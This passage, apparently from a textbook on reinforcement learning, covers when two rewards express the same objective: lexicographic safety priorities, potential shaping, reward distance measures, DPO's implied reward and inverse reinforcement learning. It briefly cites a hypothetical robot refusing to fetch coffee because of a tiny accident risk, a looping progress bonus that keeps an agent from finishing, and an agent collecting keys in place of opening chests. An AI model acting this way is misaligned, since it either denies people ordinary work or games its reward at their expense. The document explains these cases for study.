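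Strict priorities avoid both complications. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite process with lexicographic rewards has a policy that is best from every starting state and never randomizes. Their proof assumes discounting at every priority level, but the Safety First problem does not discount the chance of an injury. The conclusion still holds there if the ordinary reward is discounted. In each state, the robot can rule out every action that raises its lowest achievable chance of an injury, then maximize the ordinary reward with the remaining actions.

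| Objective | Axioms it can violate | Best policy may have to randomize | Best policy may depend on the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted return | None | No | No |
| Strict priorities | Continuity | No | No |
| Limit on an expected quantity | Independence and continuity | Yes | Yes |

A constraint on risk and a strict priority on safety can select the same policy when the limit on risk is zero. If some policy has no risk, both select the best risk-free policy. If every policy has some risk, no policy satisfies the constraint, but the strict priority still selects from the least risky policies. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a high enough penalty also works for zero-risk problems, from any starting state and without randomization. With a positive limit, the penalty may have to make a safe and an unsafe action exactly equal in value. The agent can then mix them in any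 proportion, including ones that exceed the limit.

Dropping the completeness assumption can also lead to several rewards. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a human expert judge two trajectories to be incomparable, for example when one is faster and the other safer. Under a strict priority on safety, the safer trajectory would always rank higher.

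### When tiny risks decide everything

The main objection to strict priorities is that any difference in the first quantity overrides every difference in the second. If one route has a one-in-a-billion lower chance of injury, the courier robot must take it even if every parcel arrives a week late. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over a machine's other tasks, but also gives the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing that may refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident.

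This problem is worse when a robot estimates risks from experience, because it will almost never find two exactly equal and so may never consider its second priority. Small errors in the estimates would then determine what it does. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic objectives only where the goals cannot be traded off, and note that such cases may be less common in practice.

One remedy is to treat small differences as ties. The planning method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first finds the actions whose primary cost is within a small slack of the lowest possible. It then chooses among them by the second cost, and so on through the list of priorities. The slack can add up over a run. If each of 100 steps may raise the chance of failure by 0.001, the total increase can reach 0.1.

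Slack can also make a choice depend on an option that the robot does not take. Suppose three plans have risks of 0, 0.0009 and 0.0018 and returns of 1, 2 and 3, and the slack is 0.001. With all three available, only the first two are within 0.001 of the lowest risk, so the robot chooses the second. If we remove the first plan, the lowest risk becomes 0.0009, so the third plan is also within the slack and the robot chooses it. No fixed ranking of the plans produces both choices, whether it comes from one reward or several.

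Rounding the risk to a few levels avoids this problem, since the levels do not depend on which plans are available. If the other quantities also have only a few levels, as in the binary scheme for motion planning, a single number can also represent the order. But two nearly equal risks on opposite sides of a boundary count as different, and the plan with the lower risk is preferred however much worse it is on the other quantities.

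Other systems keep separate estimates for each priority. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an agent first chooses the actions with the fewest expected violations of its norms. Among these, it prefers actions that rely least on getting around a norm, and it uses the ordinary reward to break remaining ties. This ordering reduces simple cases of norm avoidance but can fail when another route to the goal complies fully. A second version therefore adds separate estimates for reaching the goal and for complying with the norms.

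Balogh instead uses a threshold. In a small simulated world, an agent has its own task but sometimes has to bring people water, which may be poisoned. The agent scores each action's acceptability from 0 to 1, based on the harm the action might cause now or make unavoidable later. If any actions score at least 0.5, only those are permitted. Otherwise, only the highest-scoring actions are permitted. The agent uses its own reward to choose among the permitted actions.

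For example, suppose someone needs water within two steps and the water is poisoned. If the agent carries on with its own task for one step, it causes no immediate harm but leaves too little time to replace the water and deliver it. That action scores 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1, so the agent must replace it however much reward its own task offers. Balogh's trained agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes in this and a second simulated world. The guarantee depends on a correct model of what each action leads to. With a threshold, unlike a strict priority, score differences between acceptable actions don't matter. The agent can choose an action that scores 0.6 over one that scores 0.9 if the first brings more of its own reward, but it can never choose one that scores 0.49 when another scores 0.5.

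## Deciding when two rewards are the same objective

The can-collecting robot could earn 1 point for each can and lose 3 for each rescue, or earn 100 and lose 300. The best choice in every situation is the same under both rewards. Abel and Ho compare different forms of one goal to an active sentence and its passive version, which describe the same event in different words. In their view, two utilities mean the same thing when they refer to the same preference ordering. This doesn't settle what the ordering has to cover, since two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

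### Four standards

From strictest to loosest, we could call two rewards the same objective if they give:

- the same return on every trajectory
- the same ranking of trajectories
- the same ranking of policies
- the same optimal policies

Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the returns but not the ranking of trajectories.

Two rewards can also rank all policies the same way but rank trajectories differently. Suppose we swap the rewards for the two outcomes of searching on a low battery, so that the robot loses 3 points if the battery lasts and gets 2 if it dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. The average is still −0.5, so every policy keeps its value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that searches once on a low battery and then waits forever used to get a return of 2 + 9 = 11 if the battery lasted and −3 + 9 = 6 if it died. After the swap, these returns are 6 and 11, respectively.

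The original can reward and the compliance reward for the careful policy agree only on the optimal policy. The compliance reward gives 1 point for searching on a high battery or recharging on a low one. Starting on a high battery, always waiting has a value of 10 under the can reward and always searching has 8.75. Under the compliance reward, the order is reversed, with a value of 0 for always waiting and 5.5 for always searching. By the loosest standard, which requires only the same optimal policy, the two rewards are still the same objective, even though one is for collecting cans and the other was written by copying out the policy.

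When chance is involved, the standards can't all be ranked from strictest to loosest, because two rewards can rank all trajectories the same way and still have different optimal policies. Suppose a robot can take 1 point for certain or accept a gamble with even chances of 0 and 3. If we reduce the 3 to 1.5, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the gamble's average falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the robot should now refuse it.

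The answer also depends on which policies we compare. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that earns 1 point for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. A simpler reward gives 1 point for each room. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards. The simpler reward creates some ties, for example between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, but it never reverses the order of two fixed plans. It would do so if the kitchen were worth 3 points, because cleaning the kitchen alone would then earn more than cleaning the attic and bedroom together, while the simpler reward still gives more points for two rooms than for one.

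Reversals return even at 2 points if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, and does so with probability 0.9, averages 1.8 points under the detailed reward and 0.9 under the simple one. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 under both. The paper proves that when all randomizing policies are included, two rewards avoid every reversal only if they rank policies identically or if one of them makes all policies tie.

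### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Most differences between equivalent rewards come from three kinds of change. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. It then changes the reward for a move from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. For example, the can-collecting robot's potential could be 10 when its battery is high and 0 when it is low.

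| Battery | Action | Next battery | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| high | search | low | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| low | search | low | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | −3 | 9 | 6 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The robot gains nothing by draining the battery in order to recharge it, even though the last column alone might suggest that the designer cared mostly about charging. Going from high to low and back adds −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9 to the return, the same as staying on a high battery for two steps, which adds −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

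This works because each potential enters the sum twice with opposite signs, once when the robot arrives in a state and once when it leaves. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the return over T steps changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. In the example, every policy's value from a high battery falls by exactly 10, with the careful policy's falling from 13.8 to 3.8.

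Unlike shaping, an ordinary bonus for progress can change which behavior is best. Suppose a robot two steps from an exit earns 1 for leaving and an extra 0.5 whenever it moves closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving directly earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Stepping forward and back forever earns 0.5 on every second step, for a total of about 2.63, so the robot should never leave. Shaping would prevent this by subtracting points for the steps back.

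If runs can end, the potential must be 0 in the final states, because the robot never leaves them and so the potential added on entering is never subtracted. This explains why the compliance reward failed for the robot that was supposed to switch itself off in a closet, while the penalty reward worked. The two rewards differ by 1 point per step. If runs go on forever, adding 1 point per step is potential shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so the rewards are equivalent. They are not equivalent when there is a final state, because its potential has to be 0 instead of −10.

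Equivalent rewards can still differ in how easy they are to learn from. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies agents that cross small grids of walls or lava while seeing only the part of the grid near them. The learning program estimates the value of each situation, and with shaping it must estimate that value minus the potential. The potential depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, which the agent cannot see. The paper also notes that the equivalence is only approximate if the program rescales rewards during training, as many do.

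Redistribution changes how a reward varies with the next state but keeps its average for each state and action. Swapping the 2 and the −3 for a search on a low battery was one example. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition with probability zero.

### What each change preserves

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward affect the returns, the ranking of trajectories and the optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does the same for the ranking of policies. The table applies to a fixed environment without a time limit, and to trajectories that begin in a possible starting state.

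| Change | Returns | Ranking of trajectories | Ranking of policies | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Change | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Shaping, potential 0 in every starting state | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Shaping, same potential in every starting state | All shift equally | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Shaping, any potential | Shift by an amount that depends on the start | Kept only among trajectories with the same start | Kept | Kept |
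| Redistribution | Can change | Can change | Kept | Kept |

Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when we can turn one into the other by scaling, shaping and redistribution. The only changes that preserve returns are shaping with potential 0 at every start state and changes to transitions that never occur. Skalse and colleagues do not have a complete list of the changes that preserve the ranking of trajectories, because some environments allow changes beyond those they list.

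The optimal policies survive many more changes. We can choose any number ψ(s) for each state and treat it as the state's new value. We then pick new rewards so that, for every action,

average of (new reward + γψ(next state)) ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. If we set ψ to 0 everywhere, optimal actions earn 0 and all others earn any negative amount we like. The penalty reward is the case where that amount is always −1. If we set ψ to 10 everywhere, with a discount factor of 0.9, optimal actions must earn 1 and all others less than 1, which includes the compliance reward.

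These results also limit what an observer can learn about an agent's reward. An agent whose action probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another reveals more than an agent that always acts optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximizes its reward plus an entropy bonus of known size. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy has only three free probabilities in each state, or 30 in all. This leaves 10 numbers undetermined, corresponding to one potential for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same conclusion to a 2002 result in econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

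Mistakes can be informative in the same way when people compare trajectories. Suppose the probability that a person picks the better of two trajectories follows a logistic curve, so they pick it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point and 88% of the time when it is better by 2. An observer can work out the size of the difference from many repeated answers. A person who never made mistakes would pick the better trajectory every time in both cases, which would reveal only which one is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this method relies on unlimited data and on errors that follow exactly the assumed form.

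### Finding a state-only reward in disguise

Enlarging the states can turn any action-dependent reward into a state-only one. Sometimes shaping and redistribution alone can remove the dependence on the action. We can derive a test for this in three steps.

1. Average the reward over the next states to get a reward R(s, a). This is a redistribution, so it keeps the ranking of policies.
2. Add shaping with an unknown potential. On average, action a in state s now earns R(s, a) + γE[Φ | s, a] − Φ(s), where E[Φ | s, a] is the expected potential of the next state.
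3. Require this amount to be the same for every action in s.

The term Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s, so it drops out when we compare two of them. For every state s and every pair of actions a and b, we need

R(s, a) − R(s, b) = γ × (E[Φ | s, b] − E[Φ | s, a]).

If action a earns more than b, a must lead to a lower expected potential, by just enough to cancel the difference. (Many authors give the potential the opposite sign, which puts a before b on the right-hand side too.) If some potential satisfies all the equations, the state-only reward is the amount in step 2, which we can calculate with any action. If none does, no state-only reward on these states ranks all policies the same way as the original reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't affect the answer, because it multiplies the required potentials by the same number.

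Cao and colleagues prove a result of this form for an agent with an entropy bonus, using the logarithms of its action probabilities in place of the rewards. They point out that requiring a solution is restrictive because there are usually more equations than unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 30 equations, one for each independent comparison, and only 10 unknown potentials.

The robot that starts in room A or room B fails the test. Its reward is 1 for taking the door to X from A or the door to Y from B, and 0 for the other doors. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two starting rooms give

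- in A: 1 − 0 = 0.9 × (Φ(Y) − Φ(X)), so Φ(Y) must exceed Φ(X) by 1.11
- in B: 0 − 1 = 0.9 × (Φ(Y) − Φ(X)), so Φ(X) must exceed Φ(Y) by 1.11.

These contradict each other, so the reward is not a state-only reward in disguise.

Suppose instead that the door to X earns 1 from either room and the door to Y earns 0. Both equations then hold only if Φ(Y) exceeds Φ(X) by 1.11. We can set Φ(X) to −1.11 and every other potential to 0. After shaping, the door to X in room A earns 1 + 0.9 × (−1.11) = 0, the same as the door to Y, and the same is true in room B. Each step in X earns 0.9 × (−1.11) + 1.11 = 0.11. One point for choosing the door to X is therefore the same objective as 0.11 points for every step spent in X.

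The can reward fails because no single gap between the potentials of the high and low states satisfies all three comparisons between actions. On a high battery, searching earns 1 point more than waiting, which requires the high state's potential to exceed the low state's by 2.22. On a low battery, the gap must be 1.11 for waiting and recharging, and 3.33 for waiting and searching.

When there is no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the potential with the smallest total squared error, which by that measure leaves the least dependence on actions. For the can reward, the best gap for these three comparisons is 1.67, with errors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 points. For the robot with two starting rooms, the best gap is 0, so the full one-point difference between the doors remains in each room, and nothing about that reward resembles a preference between X and Y.

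The test also shows why enlarging the states always works. Suppose each state records the last transition and has a potential of −1/γ times that transition's reward. Shaping then cancels the reward for the current action and adds the reward for the previous one, divided by γ. This is the same delayed reward used to move actions into the state. The starting states have potential 0, so every return stays the same.

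A reward can fail the test and still share its optimal policy with a state-only reward. If the door to X earns 1 point more than the door to Y from room A but 4 points more from room B, the equations contradict each other. But always going to X is optimal both under this reward and under a reward for being in X. The two rewards penalize mistakes differently. If both starts are equally likely, going to Y from B lowers the expected reward four times as much as going to Y from A under the original reward, but by the same amount under any reward on rooms.

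A reward that passes may have several state-only versions. Suppose a robot alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does, and the discount factor is 0.9. Adding 0.9 points in the left room and subtracting 1 point in the right room changes the return by 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 over each pair of steps starting from the left, so we cannot tell from the robot's choices which version is correct. According to Cao and colleagues, this ambiguity arises when some group of states always follows another.

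### Rewarding only the act

The test starts with a reward for acts and checks whether an equivalent reward for states exists. We can also do the reverse and turn any reward into one that scores only the quality of the agent's choices.

The optimal advantage of an action is the value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. It is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. For the can-collecting robot, the optimal values are 13.79 with a high battery and 12.41 with a low one. Waiting with a high battery earns 1 point and leaves the battery high, so its advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 13.79 − 13.79 = −0.38.

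| Battery | Action | Average reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 2 | 0 |
| high | wait | 1 | −0.38 |
| low | search | −0.5 | −1.12 |
| low | wait | 1 | −0.24 |
| low | recharge | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we now use the last column, the advantage, as the reward. It no longer contains anything about cans. It looks like the penalty reward for the careful policy, except that each penalty depends on how much return the mistake loses. This makes it equivalent to the can reward by a stricter standard. The advantage is the original reward plus shaping that uses the optimal value as the potential, all averaged over next states, so it ranks all policies the same way as the original reward. For example, always waiting from a high battery has a value of −0.38 × 10, or about −3.8, which is its original value of 10 minus the optimal 13.8.

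So in a fixed environment, we cannot tell from the ranking of policies whether an agent cares about results or about acting correctly. Every reward for results has an equivalent that scores only acts, but a reward for acts has a state-only equivalent only if it passes the test.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that designers may already be using advantages as rewards without realizing it. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behavior, and designers assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two two-step clips both total −2, even if the agent heads for the goal in the first and walks away in the second. Most people would prefer the first. If people judge clips by how far the choices fall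 short of optimal, a program built on the assumption that they add up rewards will learn an estimate of the advantage and treat it as the reward.

If the estimate is exact, this does little harm. The best action in every state earns 0 and no action earns more, so the agent can achieve the highest possible return, 0, by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward at each step, whatever discount factor it uses with the new reward. Under the original reward for cans, a robot that ignored the future would wait when its battery was low, because waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0. Under the advantage reward it would recharge, because the advantages already take the future into account.

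Errors in the estimate can do more damage. Suppose every estimate is too high by 0.1 in an undiscounted task that ends at a goal. The best actions then earn 0.1 instead of 0. The agent can collect reward forever by never finishing if some of these actions form a loop, or if the mistakes in a loop lose less reward than the error adds. Knox and colleagues find that such errors matter only if the highest estimate in some state is not 0, and that the effect then depends on the highest total reward the agent can earn around a loop. They recommend choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage directly, which avoids the problem and requires no further training.

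A reward close to the advantage can still be useful for learning, because it gives immediate information about each step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) considers this for a system that writes computer-checked proofs. The original reward comes only at the end of a proof. With a potential that increases with the value of the proof so far, valid steps would receive positive rewards, the first error would receive a negative one, and later steps would receive 0. The true values are unknown, so the paper uses this construction as a guide to designing a good step-by-step signal and does not claim that its actual signal preserves optimal policies.

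### The reward in a language model's probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the connection between policies and advantages to train language models. It starts with a reference model, a set of prompts, and people's choices between pairs of responses. An older method first trains a separate model to predict a reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. It then trains the language model to maximize this reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from the reference model.

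With this penalty, there is exactly one best policy, and it usually randomizes. It gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. People compare responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels, and the difference in reward depends only on the two models' probabilities. DPO therefore doesn't train a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model's probabilities directly until the reward differences they imply match people's choices as well as possible.

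Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1, and after training the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With β equal to 1, the implied reward is log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 for A and log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for B, apart from a shared constant. B has the higher implied reward, even though the trained model still writes A four times as often as B. Based on these rewards, people would be predicted to choose B about 69% of the time.

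The shared constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell from the probabilities whether a good answer to one prompt gets a higher reward than a good answer to another. In the earlier terms, each prompt is a starting state, and its constant works like a potential at that state. Doubling the rewards does change the objective, because the best policy would then differ more from the reference model unless β doubled too.

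*From r to Q* shows that the same relationship holds for each token. If s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text after it, then

β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the optimal value, including the penalty for departing from the reference model. The right-hand side is the reward plus potential shaping without discounting. It is also an advantage. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses a similar one-to-one relationship in tasks beyond text, and trains a policy on people's preferences without learning a reward or an advantage separately.

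For example, suppose a model writes two-word answers. The first word is "hot" or "cold", the second is "tea" or "soup", and the reference model picks each option with probability 1/2. Only "hot tea" earns a reward, which is 1.61 points given at the end. With β = 1, the best policy writes "hot tea" with probability 5/8 and each other answer with probability 1/8. The logarithms of the probability ratios are as follows.

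| Answer | Original reward | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 1.61 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| hot soup | 0 | 0.41 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| cold tea | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| cold soup | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Each sum is 0.69 less than the original reward, so the differences between answers are unchanged. But the implied reward assigns credit to individual words. The word "hot" gets 0.41 because it makes the good answer possible, and after "cold" the reward is the same whichever word comes second.

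*From r to Q* concludes that a language model is always optimal for some reward on tokens. This is another version of the claim that every policy maximizes something, and it covers randomizing policies because the objective includes more than expected reward. It also applies to a model that nobody trained on preferences. A DPO-trained model's implied reward is informative because training fitted it to people's choices, and it could have failed to predict them.

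### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, but a learned reward will rarely match the intended one exactly. The size of the difference between two rewards doesn't show how close they are to being equivalent. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 100 are far apart by this measure, though they rank all policies the same way. If we multiply a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001, the two results are very close, though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

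In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It removes the effect of potential shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over a fixed selection of states and actions, then computes the correlation between the adjusted rewards, which ignores positive scaling. The distance is 0 if they are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are perfectly opposed. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward when the other is correct. EPIC does not remove redistribution because it does not use the transition probabilities. It can therefore assign a positive distance to the two rewards in the can example that differ only in the swapped values for a search, even though they rank all policies identically.

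STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of measures that do use the transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the three-step calculation.

1. Replace all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution with a single representative. One way is to choose any fixed policy and calculate how much better or worse each action is than following that policy.
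2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scaling.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

We apply this to the can reward, its shaped version with potentials 10 and 0, and the compliance reward for the careful policy. Our fixed policy is to wait in both states. Under the can reward, this policy has a value of 10 in either state, so searching once on a high battery and then waiting forever gives 2 + 9 = 11, which is 1 more than always waiting. The other entries are calculated the same way.

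| Battery and action | Can reward (average) | Shaped version (average) | Compliance reward | Step 1, both can rewards | Step 1, compliance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, search | 2 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| high, wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low, search | −0.5 | 4 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| low, wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low, recharge | 0 | 9 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Step 1 makes the two can rewards identical, so the distance between them is 0. If we measure size by the square root of the sum of squares, the distance between the can reward and the compliance reward is 1.41. The largest possible distance is 2, for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. So the can and compliance rewards are about as far apart as unrelated rewards, although they have the same optimal policy.

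Every STARC measure comes with two guarantees. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that is at least as good under the reward it is optimizing. Its loss under the correct reward is at most the product of a constant, the range between the best and worst policies under the correct reward, and the distance between the two rewards. If the constant is 2, the range is 100 points and the distance is 0.01, the agent can lose at most 2 points. Conversely, a large distance guarantees that some such switch causes a loss of at least the same product with a smaller constant. The constants depend on the environment and the discount factor. All measures with both guarantees differ by at most constant factors and give a distance of 0 exactly when two rewards rank policies the same way.

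These guarantees concern the worst pair of policies, which may not be the pair that matters. An agent trained on the compliance reward could switch from always waiting to always searching and lose 1.25 points under the can reward, but it would lose nothing if it kept improving until it reached the careful policy.

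## Testing a reward in a changed environment

Two rewards with the same optimal policy in one environment can favor different actions in another. For example, the can-collecting robot's two candidate rewards lead to the same behavior in its office, but would lead to different behavior if its battery never died. What we can learn about a reward by changing the environment depends on what we change.

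### Moving the charger

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a charger in cell 1. A robot starts in cell 3. At each step it sends its motors the command "left" or "right" and moves one cell that way, or stays where it is if a wall blocks it. We watch it choose "left" every time, so it reaches the charger in two steps and stays there. At least three rewards make this behavior strictly optimal:

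- the charger reward: 1 point for each step at the charger
- the cell reward: 1 point for each step in cell 1
- the command reward: 1 point for each "left" command

With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's value is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 under both the charger reward and the cell reward, and 10 under the command reward.

Now we move the charger to cell 5. Under the charger reward, always choosing "right" is worth 8.1 and always choosing "left" is worth 0, so the robot should turn around. Under the cell reward, "left" is still worth 8.1 and "right" is worth 0. Under the command reward, "left" is worth 10 and "right" is worth 0. A robot that keeps going left could therefore have either the cell reward or the command reward. To tell these two apart, we can put the charger back and rewire the motors so that each command moves the robot the opposite way.

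| Environment | Best command, charger reward | Best command, cell reward | Best command, command reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | left | left | left |
| Charger moved to cell 5 | right | left | left |
| Motors rewired | right | right | left |

If the state includes the charger's position as well as the robot's, the charger reward depends only on the state. In the original corridor the charger never moves, so an observer cannot tell whether the robot's behavior depends on the charger's position.

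Trained agents have failed tests of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, a reward for keys and a reward for chests favored much the same behavior.

### Relabeling the command reward

We can turn the command reward into a state-only reward by adding the last command to the state. The robot then earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in every state whose last command is "left", and 0 in the starting state. With the charger in cell 5, always choosing "left" has a value of

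0 + 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.81 × 1.11 + … = 10,

and always choosing "right" has a value of 0. These are the values that the command reward gave before the relabeling. The robot still goes left, away from the charger.

The same is true in every other version of the corridor, because the relabeled reward and the command reward give the same return along each sequence of cells and commands, wherever the commands lead. So moving the charger or rewiring the motors cannot distinguish the two rewards. The relabeled reward depends only on the state, but the relevant part of the state records what the robot did.

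Only a change to the record can distinguish the relabeled reward from the command reward. Suppose a fault makes the record show "left" whatever the robot does. Every policy then has a value of 10 under the relabeled reward, while the command reward still gives 10 for "left" and 0 for "right".

### Learning rewards that carry over

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) study which inferred rewards still work when an agent's actions have new effects. They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition function considered.

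The optimal advantage usually fails this requirement. Under the cell reward, the optimal values of cells 1 to 5 are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. In cell 3, "left" has an advantage of 0 and "right" has an advantage of 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. If a program stores these numbers as rewards for commands, "left" still gets the higher reward after we rewire the motors, although it now leads away from cell 1. Potential shaping would still work after the change if it used the cell where the robot actually arrives instead of the cell where the command used to lead.

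Fu and his coauthors train a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from a learner's, and train the learner to produce moves that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier's score has one term for the reward and another for shaping. The shaping term can account for the difference between the true reward and the advantage, so the reward term can depend on the state alone.

They prove that a state-only reward learned this way equals the true reward plus a constant, and so works under any transitions, if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, and the expert must maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. The third condition concerns the environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all the states. The corridor meets this condition. An environment where a robot alternates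 between two rooms whatever it does fails it, because neither room can lead to both. Conversely, they show that a learned reward that works under all transitions must be state-only.

In one experiment, the agent had to get around a wall in a maze. The opening was on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only the version of the method with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Other learned rewards favored the now-blocked left route. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forward, then disabled and shrank its two front legs.

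| What the researchers carried over to the damaged ant | Average score |
|---|---|
| The old policy | −58.8 |
| A learned state-only reward | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

With the learned reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, something it had never done in training. But it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when the environment stays the same. On one such running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

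The theorem assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state, so it doesn't show this. If our robot has the command reward, an observer who considers only rewards that depend on the state alone may conclude from its constant "left" commands that it wants to be in cell 1. That conclusion leads to a wrong prediction once we rewire the motors.

### Choosing informative environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. They assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state and never changes. If the observer can create any transitions, experiments can identify the reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states cannot be distinguished from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and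 1.

Because no experiment can rule out a constant reward, Amin and Singh require their method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. The method has three steps.

1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. Pair the winners again until one state remains, which has the highest reward.
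2. Find the state with the lowest reward in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the two options are about equally good.

The odds in the last step give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needs few experiments because each one can test many states at once. With 16 states, finding the best state takes 4 experiments and finding the worst takes another 4. Ten more experiments give every reward to within 0.001, since each one halves the remaining range of odds.

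Real observers have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulate an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, as a psychologist might for a mouse. One cell has a reward of 10, five have 1, and the rest have 0. On average, even the best method they tried with a single maze misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5 points. With several mazes, the experimenter can learn, for example, whether a mouse that passes through one cell on its way to another also values the first cell.

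These experiments can also show that the assumption of a state-only reward is wrong. In Bob's task, for example, the effects of his actions were swapped between two environments, and no single reward on states could produce his choices in both.

### When a small change ruins the prediction

Inferring the reward becomes much harder if it may also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer may then learn almost nothing about the average rewards of actions whose effects have changed, because rewards can be redistributed across next states in ways that preserve only their original averages.

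When the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, its original reward is 2 if the battery lasts and −3 if it dies. Each happens half the time, so the average is −0.5. Rewards of 52 and −53 have the same average, as do −48 and 47, so all three pairs lead to the same behavior. If a slightly better battery lasts 60% of the time, the averages become 0 for the original pair, 10 for the second and −10 for the third. An observer who learned the second pair would then expect the robot to search at every opportunity, while one who learned the third would expect it never to search.

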